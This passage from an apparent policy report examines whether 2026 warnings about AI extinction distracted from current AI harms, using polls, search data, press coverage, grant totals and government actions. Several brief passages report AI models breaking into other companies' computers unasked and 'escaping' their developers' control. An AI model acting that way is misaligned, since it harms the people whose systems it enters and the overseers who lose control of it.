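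If concern about AI becomes part of belonging to one party, further warnings may increase it among that party's voters but leave it unchanged, or even reduce it, among others. Responses to YouGov's repeated question are consistent with this, but conservatives' concern stayed level, so there is no sign yet of a backlash.

### Whether other worries fell

Polls can also help test the distraction hypothesis, and they offer the most evidence on jobs. Gallup (2026), Pew, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and YouGov (2026) have each asked at least twice whether AI will reduce the number of jobs.

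| Pollster | Expected fewer jobs, earlier | Expected fewer jobs, later |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| YouGov | No significant difference (September 2025) | 63% (February 2026) |

Worry about jobs rose in three of the four series and fell in none, over roughly the same period that worry about extinction rose. In Gallup's polls, the largest change was among adults under 30, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising from 62% to 75% in a year. McClain and Park (2026) describe a similar trend in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. If fear of catastrophe were displacing fear of unemployment, worry about jobs should have fallen.

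The evidence has two weaknesses. Expecting fewer jobs in ten or twenty years is a forecast, so it is only loosely a worry about *current* harm. All four series also stop before September, so they can't show the effect of that month's warnings. They are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but they don't test the effect of Coxon's post.

Polling after the post also gives little support to the distraction hypothesis. Quinnipiac made respondents choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. The question is useful because it forces a ranking, which most polls don't, and because a public preoccupied with rogue superintelligence should have answered differently. However, Quinnipiac had not published the same question in an earlier poll, so the share more concerned about AI agents could have been much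 lower in the spring, say 15%, and rising quickly.

Concern about extinction was also much less common than other worries about technology. In early 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In comparison, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Even if that figure had risen by half in September, it would still have been the smallest of the four.

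People's overall judgement of AI hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac calls little changed since 30 March. In those six months, OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers, and Hubinger gave his estimate. The result doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because the question was about daily life. Someone who has just become afraid that AI will kill her in 2035 may still find it useful for writing emails, in which case she should give Quinnipiac the same answer as before.

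Opinion had also turned against AI before the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. The September warnings reached people who were already fairly hostile to AI, some of whom could hardly become more so.

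Many people were still hopeful about AI after the warnings. CBS News found people optimistic about AI's contribution to science in the same poll in which most worried that it would act on its own to harm people. According to the title of YouGov's late-September report, many Americans expect big benefits from AI. Like Amodei, the public seems able to believe in both AI's benefits and its dangers.

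### Trust in company leaders

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. The poll came three weeks after one company's employees warned publicly that their company might get everybody killed, but it doesn't by itself show that the warnings caused the distrust.

No earlier poll asked the same question, so the result can't be compared directly, but distrust was already common in polls taken before September. In February, YouGov found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI itself. In May, CBS News found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers. In the Bentley and Gallup poll, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The warnings clearly didn't create this distrust, though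 they may have increased it.

Distrust of company leaders is also different from disbelief in their warnings. In a Politico poll that asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity, about half of respondents said these leaders genuinely believe it. Another 26% took the view, popular among critics, that the statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

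Together with Quinnipiac's result, this implies that many people think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. If 50% of the public think the leaders are sincere and 74% don't trust them, the two groups add up to 124%, so at least 24% must belong to both, though this is approximate because the figures come from different polls. Their position is reasonable, because someone who believes that Altman is truly afraid of what he is building has a good reason not to trust him to go on building it.

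That may also help to explain why conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. People who think a leader is reckless or greedy don't find him credible, even if he is sincere.

### Extinction and the list of important issues

In Jain's poll from early June, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was probable but did not name AI as a top issue.

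That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. About 7% (2 out of 27) of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity named it as a top issue, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone were only slightly more likely to treat it as a political priority.

Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes a bit too far. Each voter could name only two issues, and somebody struggling to pay rent may put prices first while still caring a great deal about AI. The question gave no date, so some voters may have been thinking of something centuries away. Others may not have meant it, like many of Politico's 17%. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to mobilise people by convincing them that AI is deadly, because many voters already believe this and it isn't affecting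 their priorities.

The September figures can't show whether Coxon's post changed this, because they all come from questions that specifically asked about AI, so they don't measure its salience. If The Argument's pollsters repeated their question and 12% of voters named AI, that would be a much better sign of mobilisation than any of the large percentages in the September headlines.

### Why polls can't isolate the warnings

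Too much else was going on in 2026 to isolate the effect of the warnings on the polls. Over the summer, about a week apart, OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic admitted a similar escape by its own models. In the week of Coxon's post, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. By the middle of the month, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. Models were improving throughout the year, and people were using them at work. Candidates were also campaigning for the congressional elections on 3 November.

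Any of these could have changed the polls. Quinnipiac introduced its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the warnings and the incidents. It may not be possible, even in principle, to say how much of the rise each caused, because neither may have had the same effect alone. Coxon warned that AI could escape human control shortly after two companies had admitted that theirs had, and far fewer people might have listened to him without those admissions.

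The election poses a different problem because it can change people's answers without changing their beliefs. When a subject becomes part of a campaign, some people start answering questions about it as supporters of their side. A Democrat annoyed by Trump's enthusiasm for AI might move from "somewhat serious" to "very serious" without having read anything Hubinger wrote.

A poll that happened to be under way when Coxon's post appeared could give better evidence. Suppose a pollster had interviewed 1,000 people during the week of 8 September, half of them before the post and half in the two days after it. The summer's incidents, the election and the state of the technology would have been nearly the same for both halves, so a difference between them would mostly reflect the post and the coverage of it. A sample of that size could detect a change of about 6 points but would miss a smaller one,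 and it could not measure effects that took a month to develop.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned a panel about AI in February and March, and questioned 93% of them again in June and July. Those interviews provide an unusually good baseline. If Annenberg returned to the panel, it could see which people had become more worried since the summer, and whether those people had heard of Coxon. This would be much better than comparing two samples of different people, though it still wouldn't be an experiment, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

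### October and November

The American results above were all collected by 30 September, so they cover at most the first three weeks after Coxon's post and can't show whether any change lasted.

British polls hint that attention moved back towards ordinary matters. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That same month, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which it presented as a response to the week's warnings. By late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week regardless. This is weak evidence of a shift, because a pollster that asks about everyday use will naturally hear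 about everyday worries.

General concern about AI in the United States rose sharply in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out and the year of the extinction statement, and it has not gone back down in Pew's surveys. Fear of extinction was less durable. In 2023 more than 40% of both liberals and conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about it, but by the end of 2024 the figure for all adults was down to 36%, and it did not recover until the following summer. The effects of the political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had also disappeared about two months later. If September 2026 follows the same pattern, many people will stop thinking about extinction within a year or so but keep a somewhat lower opinion of AI and the companies that make it.

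## What searches, press coverage and funding show about attention

Attention can shift without changing what people say about their worries in polls and experiments. A woman might be just as worried about biased hiring software in 2026 as she was in 2022, while the reporter who used to cover it now writes about superintelligence and the foundation that funded research on it now funds something else. Searches, news articles and grants are better evidence of this kind of distraction because they record what people did. Critics often claim that such distraction is happening without checking this evidence. Morris, for instance, worries that stories of AI doom might take the public's focus from more pressing criticisms, but she gives no count of either.

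### Share and amount

Articles about AI's current harms can become a smaller share of AI coverage even as their number rises, but only if total coverage grows. For example, two newspapers might each publish 16 articles a month on current harms and 4 on extinction. After a wave of warnings, one expands its AI coverage and publishes 24 of each, while the other has room for only 20 AI articles and publishes 10 of each. The share about current harms falls from 80% to 50% at both newspapers, but the first publishes 8 more articles about them a month and the second publishes 6 fewer.

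Only the second newspaper clearly fits the distraction hypothesis. The share of attention therefore matters most where total attention is fixed, like the hours in a legislative committee's week. It matters less for news about AI, because the amount of that news has grown.

### The first wave of warnings

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, noticed that people on both sides of this argument gave answers without evidence, so he looked for some in policy, searches, social media followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism. His analysis covers only the first wave of warnings, in the spring of that year, which included an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the statement on extinction.

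President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that warnings about existential risk had not crowded out current harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against harmful AI, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The AI safety summit that Britain held that November suggests the opposite, since three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gives this less weight because the organisers had said that existing processes were better suited to dealing with current harms. That may be true, but the organisers might have said the same if existential risk had distracted them from those harms.

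His Google search data begin in January 2022. He tracked 14 topics, people and organisations connected with current harms. People searched for 11 of them more often after the warnings than between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. He then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. This table gives six of his results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

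| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |

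For ten of the 14, the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered searches. Grunewald names copyright as a possible exception among the harms, but his interval for AI ethics also lies entirely below zero. The two clear increases were in searches for Bender, a critic, and for a campaign group. The warnings may have made people more curious about the public argument over AI, in which Bender was prominent, but not about the harms she described.

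These estimates are shaky, however. A big copyright lawsuit in the wrong month could distort one. As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in existential risk also increased searches for people who warn about it. It increased searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky by only 0.1, a quarter of the effect for Bender. Yudkowsky had just argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development, so he should have gained more from the warnings than Bender did. The estimates probably also reflect something other than interest in existential risk.

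On Twitter, people who focus on current harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before them. Bender, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers. The Ford Foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $114,000 a year under a five-year grant made in 2021 to about $443,000 a year under a three-year grant made in August 2023. Its support for Hanna's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a deadline. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, though, so some of this money may reflect opinions they had formed before the warnings.

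Grunewald also asked whether climate change had distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Exposure to dirty outdoor air has fallen over the past decade in richer countries but not in poorer ones. He admits this can't settle the question, since the air might have improved faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

Grunewald concluded that there was some reason to think warnings about existential risk had not taken attention or money from current harms, though each piece of evidence was weak alone. That seems about right for 2023. He says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He also came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. This goes too far, because two officials who agree about the size of both risks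 may still have to decide how to divide one budget between those risks.

### Searches up to late 2025

Search data also bear on whether warnings mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked extinction last, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 open letter, the extinction statement and Britain's summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a boy called Adam Raine.

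This seems to contradict Grunewald, who found that interest in existential risk rose sharply in spring 2023, but the results probably differ because they use different scales. Grunewald standardised each topic against its own history, so a small rise in a topic that few people follow can look as big as a large rise in a popular one. When several searches are plotted on the same scale, a surge in a rare one can look flat. Interest in extinction could therefore have multiplied in 2023 and still have been negligible next to interest in other subjects.

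The August 2025 episode suggests that a current harm got people interested in rules when warnings of extinction hadn't. It also fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, since more than two years of prominent warnings had evidently not stopped the public from caring about a harm that had already happened. But this is only one episode, and few people who fear extinction will search for "AI extinction". The data also stop before the much more widely read warnings of September 2026.

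### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The second period ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes most of the first wave of warnings. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

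Two annotators read 400 of the sentences with such language to identify the dangers they described. Between the two periods, the share presenting AI as a source of danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. More definite threats, such as fraud, made up the rest and rose from 22% to 36% by the first count and from 15% to 37% by the second. Coverage of specific threats therefore grew in both share and amount during the same months as coverage of vague ones. A vague threat isn't necessarily extinction, so the study doesn't directly compare current harms with existential risk.

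In the same articles, sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking like a person fell from 3.22% to 2.33% of all sentences that mentioned AI, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) sorted 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI, published up to 25 October 2023, by the kind of risk they discussed. Of these, 31 argued about a concrete present risk, 11 about a hypothetical or existential risk, and 32 about neither. Both kinds of risk came up more often from January 2023, but mentions of present risks increased more. Discussion of current harms therefore grew in these articles while the warnings were at their height. The sample is tiny, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 articles on hypothetical or existential risk.

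On 18 February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* printed an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. That warning may have prompted another article, printed six days later, whose title means "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". One of its writers, Moa Johansson, also worked on the study, though a colleague classified the article. People who complain that such warnings distract from other harms usually go on to describe those harms, which adds to the coverage of them.

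Extinction was also a minor subject in a much larger sample. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, 33% covered law and rights, including privacy and discrimination, and 7% covered existential risk. An article could count in more than one category. The model made many mistakes, but even if it had missed half of the articles on existential risk, articles on law and rights would still have been more than twice as common. The figures combine almost three years of news, so they can't show whether the share for current harms dipped in spring 2023.

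Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. But in YouGov's polls since 2023, fear of extinction has stayed level among conservatives and risen among liberals, so the amount of coverage is a poor predictor of what readers will come to believe.

Automatic sorting can also blur the distinction that matters most here, between predicted catastrophes and the problems of existing technology. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a category that combines extinction with ordinary software failures. In that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about the end of humanity. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used software to identify topics in 371,312 newspaper articles,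 and one topic combined "doomsday" with autonomous weapons, which already exist.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found that Reddit posts about harms from AI became more frequent throughout an 18-month period. Jumps coincided with releases or updates of particular models, which suggests that people were reacting mostly to the technology itself. The newspaper samples all end by October 2024, so they can't show which stories, if any, editors dropped to cover Coxon and Hubinger.

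### Grants

Spending on AI safety is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of both totals, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another, and because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

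Foundations that care mostly about current harms are also spending more. In October 2025, ten of them launched a joint programme called Humanity AI (*Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security (*Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, MacArthur Foundation). Their first joint grants, in May 2026, totalled more than $18 million, including $500,000 for the AI Now Institute to work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government (*Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, Ford Foundation).

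Suppose Humanity AI spends exactly $100 million every year. Its share of the combined money would fall from 15% with Manifund's 2025 total for safety funding to 5% with the 2026 total, even though funding for work on current harms would not have fallen. Neither Humanity AI's spending nor Manifund's totals cover everything spent on their respective causes, and some money supports both. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, is interested in both AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models.

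There is little sign that funders have moved from current harms to extinction risk. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have been in the field for a long time, and the version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on LessWrong notes that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Some of the growth in 2026 was also under way well before Coxon's post. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, nearly doubled its giving to $64 million, but applications for its main round had closed in April. Hearing about extinction might still draw in new donors who would otherwise have funded work on current harms, but lists of grants can't show whether this has happened.

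### What would have happened without the warnings

Rising totals don't rule out distraction, because the totals might have risen more without the warnings. Suppose that articles about current harms rose from 100 a month to 150 after a wave of warnings. If ChatGPT's popularity alone would have raised the number to 200, the warnings reduced coverage by 50 articles a month. If it would have raised the number only to 120, the warnings added 30. A researcher who only counted articles couldn't tell which had happened.

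Grunewald's search model was an attempt to solve this problem, but it works only if it accounts for everything else that affects searches. Chance differences in the timing of warnings might offer a better test. Some warnings come out on quiet days, and others on the day of an earthquake or an election, when newspapers have little room for them. An earthquake is unrelated to how many people a biased algorithm has harmed, so researchers could compare coverage of current harms in the weeks after each kind of warning, once the other news had faded. If warnings displace current harms, coverage of those harms should be lower after warnings that came out on quiet days. The comparison would need dozens of warnings, and it wouldn't work for grants, which foundations plan months ahead.

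## How governments and legislators have responded

Governments can act on a warning in ways the public can't, such as by holding a summit, funding an institute to test AI, or stopping a company from releasing a model. They also respond to accidents, elections and lobbyists, often at the same time, so an official who acts after hearing that transformative AI is imminent might have done the same without hearing it.

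### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

Less than two weeks after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed steps towards governing AI globally and said the world must take the experts' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he treated the signatories' opinion as that of experts in general. He also made their claim stronger by saying they had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war, when they had asked governments to give the risk of extinction the same priority as nuclear war. In the same remarks he launched a policy brief on online misinformation and said generative AI must not distract the world from the damage digital technology was already doing.

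Britain did more than any other country. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, and announced a summit on AI safety eight days after it. In October he quoted the statement in a speech, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and the United States announced its own.

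Governments were so interested in AI that year because of ChatGPT. In April, before the extinction statement, Britain had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. But a government reacting only to a popular chatbot would probably have held a summit about jobs, copyright and cheating in schools. Most of the discussions of risk at Bletchley instead concerned dangers like losing control of future AI, a worry Sunak had evidently taken from the people issuing warnings. This is probably the clearest case of a warning changing what governments did, although the statement itself gave no date. The effect also lasted. Several bills now before Congress would strengthen the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

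Officials were also doing a good deal about current harms. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, said in a speech in London during the summit that a faulty algorithm that cuts off an old man's health care is an existential threat to him. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 that year, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Six states limited the use of AI in profiling, and three passed laws on generative AI and deepfakes in political adverts. Some of these laws might have gone further without the warnings, but it is hard to argue that the warnings distracted legislators from current harms in a year when they did so much more about them.

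### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Hatz and colleagues also surveyed elected officials of American counties, cities and townships, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022 the officials were about evenly divided over whether AI's overall effect by 2100 would be good or bad, but a year later 55% expected it to be bad and 22% expected it to be good.

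The researchers think ChatGPT is the most likely cause but can't rule out others. The second survey happened to be under way when the extinction statement came out on 30 May. If enough officials answered before and after that date, comparing the two groups would show whether the statement had any further effect.

These officials expected fairly ordinary effects from AI. From the researchers' list of possible effects, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. The most popular policies were stricter data privacy (80%) and retraining for workers (76%), and a small majority wanted hiring software audited for bias. So the highly publicized warnings of spring 2023 had not left them thinking only about superintelligence. But 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and regulation is easier to support for people who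 don't expect to make such decisions.

### Paris, February 2025

Anthropic called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity. The company said that AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. It wanted governments to make companies' safety plans transparent, measure the dangers of AI and track its effects on jobs.

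Vice-President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain objected that the declaration didn't address national security enough, a position closer to Anthropic's than to Vance's.

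Anthropic's statement came too late to influence any of this. Amodei had been saying since October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, so the American delegation could have known about the claim. But the presidential election explains Vance's speech much better. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, three weeks before the speech. France had also planned a broader summit from the start, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI.

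The Trump administration did not give current harms more attention when it stopped talking about catastrophe, although the distraction hypothesis implies that it should have. In his Paris speech, Vance also criticised European rules on privacy and online content. That summer some Republicans, including Representative Jay Obernolte, supported a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the moratorium would have overridden every state law specific to AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". That would have included laws on deepfakes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. People who oppose regulating AI often oppose rules on both catastrophic risks and current harms, so efforts to pass either kind can fail for the same reason.

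### The White House after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people who expected a rapid take-off had predicted that the leading AI would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that several companies had instead kept overtaking one another (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He also allowed that the situation could change. The passages quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) do not mention GPT-5, so the evidence linking his post to the launch is mostly its timing.

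Around the same time, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a distraction, had done harm, and was "now effectively proven wrong".

The newsletter Transformer disagreed with Sacks within about a week of the launch. Its article *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* quoted his post and warned that the launch had given people like him a false sense of security. GPT-5 was a refinement of earlier models, but OpenAI had given it a name that led people to expect a leap. Its performance matched the trend METR had measured in the length of tasks AI can complete.

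Sacks's argument that events had disproved imminent AGI was weak even in 2025, and nobody could fairly make it now. *AI 2027*, for example, put the take-off in 2027, so the absence of one in August 2025 was no evidence against that forecast. Parts of his post have held up, since no company has a monopoly on advanced AI and the leading companies still compete fiercely. But he also wrote that models had to be heavily prompted and their output checked. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code.

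The launch of GPT-5 probably didn't change White House policy much either. The administration had published its AI Action Plan two weeks earlier, on 23 July, and both men came from technology investing. The public's disappointment gave them a new argument for policies they already supported.

Their disbelief helps explain some of their policies. That September, Krishnan said the race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). That is a sensible goal if AI is a valuable product like any other, but if AGI were two years away, market share would matter much less than keeping the chips that could build it. In August, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales, which would be very hard to defend to someone who believed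 Amodei's dates.

The AI Now Institute argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to act while existing AI affects people's lives. This criticism is plausible for a government that believes in AGI, but it doesn't fit Sacks and Krishnan, who wanted light regulation and thought AGI was overhyped.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

European officials were more willing to believe the predicted dates. In May 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told an EU budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. In November a group of scientists published an open letter asking her to retract the statement. They complained that the Commission had based it on marketing by company leaders, including Amodei and Altman.

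The scientists were right to ask for better evidence, since a company leader's forecast is a poor basis for an official one. Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than they probably expected, given AI's progress in mathematics since then. But "approach human reasoning" is so vague that she could have claimed to be right in almost any year.

Later that November the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. It said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and that it wanted to make European business more competitive, which had been a priority since Mario Draghi's report on the subject in September 2024. Von der Leyen's forecast that human-level reasoning was a year away probably did little to distract the Commission from present harms such as biased hiring software. She had used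 it to illustrate how quickly a long-term budget can go out of date, and a belief that AI is about to become far more powerful would be an odd reason to relax the rules on it.

### Mythos and the change in the White House

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software. The White House's behaviour changed within weeks. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, says officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security began talking about balancing innovation and safety, and even about making companies get approval for new models, as drug makers must for new drugs. Trump signed an order that let companies volunteer their models for testing by the National Security Agency before release.

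On 12 June the government went further and used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

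This is the best available evidence on what moves officials, because much else stayed the same, including the president and most of his advisers. Anthropic had been telling them for more than a year that transformative AI was near, without much effect. The new element was an AI that could already do something dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan also cited Mythos as her reason for joining Obernolte on a bill, after he had tried for months to recruit a Democrat.

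Demonstrating one danger doesn't persuade officials of every other danger. The White House's measures dealt mainly with hacking. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation, Congress had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

That summer, Amodei published his own account of the change. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei predicts that if AI keeps improving at this rate for just another year or two, it will probably become the "country of geniuses" he has been forecasting. That is slightly later than the date of 2026 or 2027 that Anthropic, in Paris, had called possible, but still well before 2030.

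His proposals on safety are much more specific than Hubinger's warning. He wants the government to treat the most powerful models as it treats aircraft:

- An independent body would test each one for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, to escape human control, and to automate AI research.
- The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those four risks.
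- Companies would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

The essay also covers some current or near-term harms. Amodei suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and a basic income if job losses are large and permanent. He would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. The essay has no proposals on deepfakes or biased hiring.

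Amodei claims little credit for his earlier warnings. He writes that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything about AI while it still looked like the latest consumer app. He thinks they are open to action now because they can see its risks, have felt some of its economic effects, and face a public that has turned against unregulated AI. His account is more believable because he heads a company that had issued warnings for years, and so had reason to credit them with the change.

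Amodei also stands to gain or lose from the rules. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, a response to an earlier essay, Frazier (2026) advised policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously but remember how much money he has at stake. Mandatory testing could favour large companies like his, but a government with the power to block models could also block Anthropic's, as it had just done with Fable 5.

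### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of slowing AI development, such as ways for each company and country to verify that the others were slowing down too. They didn't yet ask for a slowdown itself. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

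The statement contained no forecast date, but it makes little sense unless such AI might come fairly soon. It appeared a week after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face incident, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. The incident may have persuaded some signatories whom years of warnings had not.

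Many people in Washington and the industry objected that slowing down would help China. The signatories had tried to anticipate this objection by asking for an international effort, which outside experts compared to nuclear arms control. Another obstacle was that about 40% of the American stock market depended on optimism about AI. In January, Sacks had argued that pessimism could lose America the race (Fortune, 2026). In September, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The proposal has a real problem if China would ignore an agreement, but Coxon's motives don't affect whether it would.

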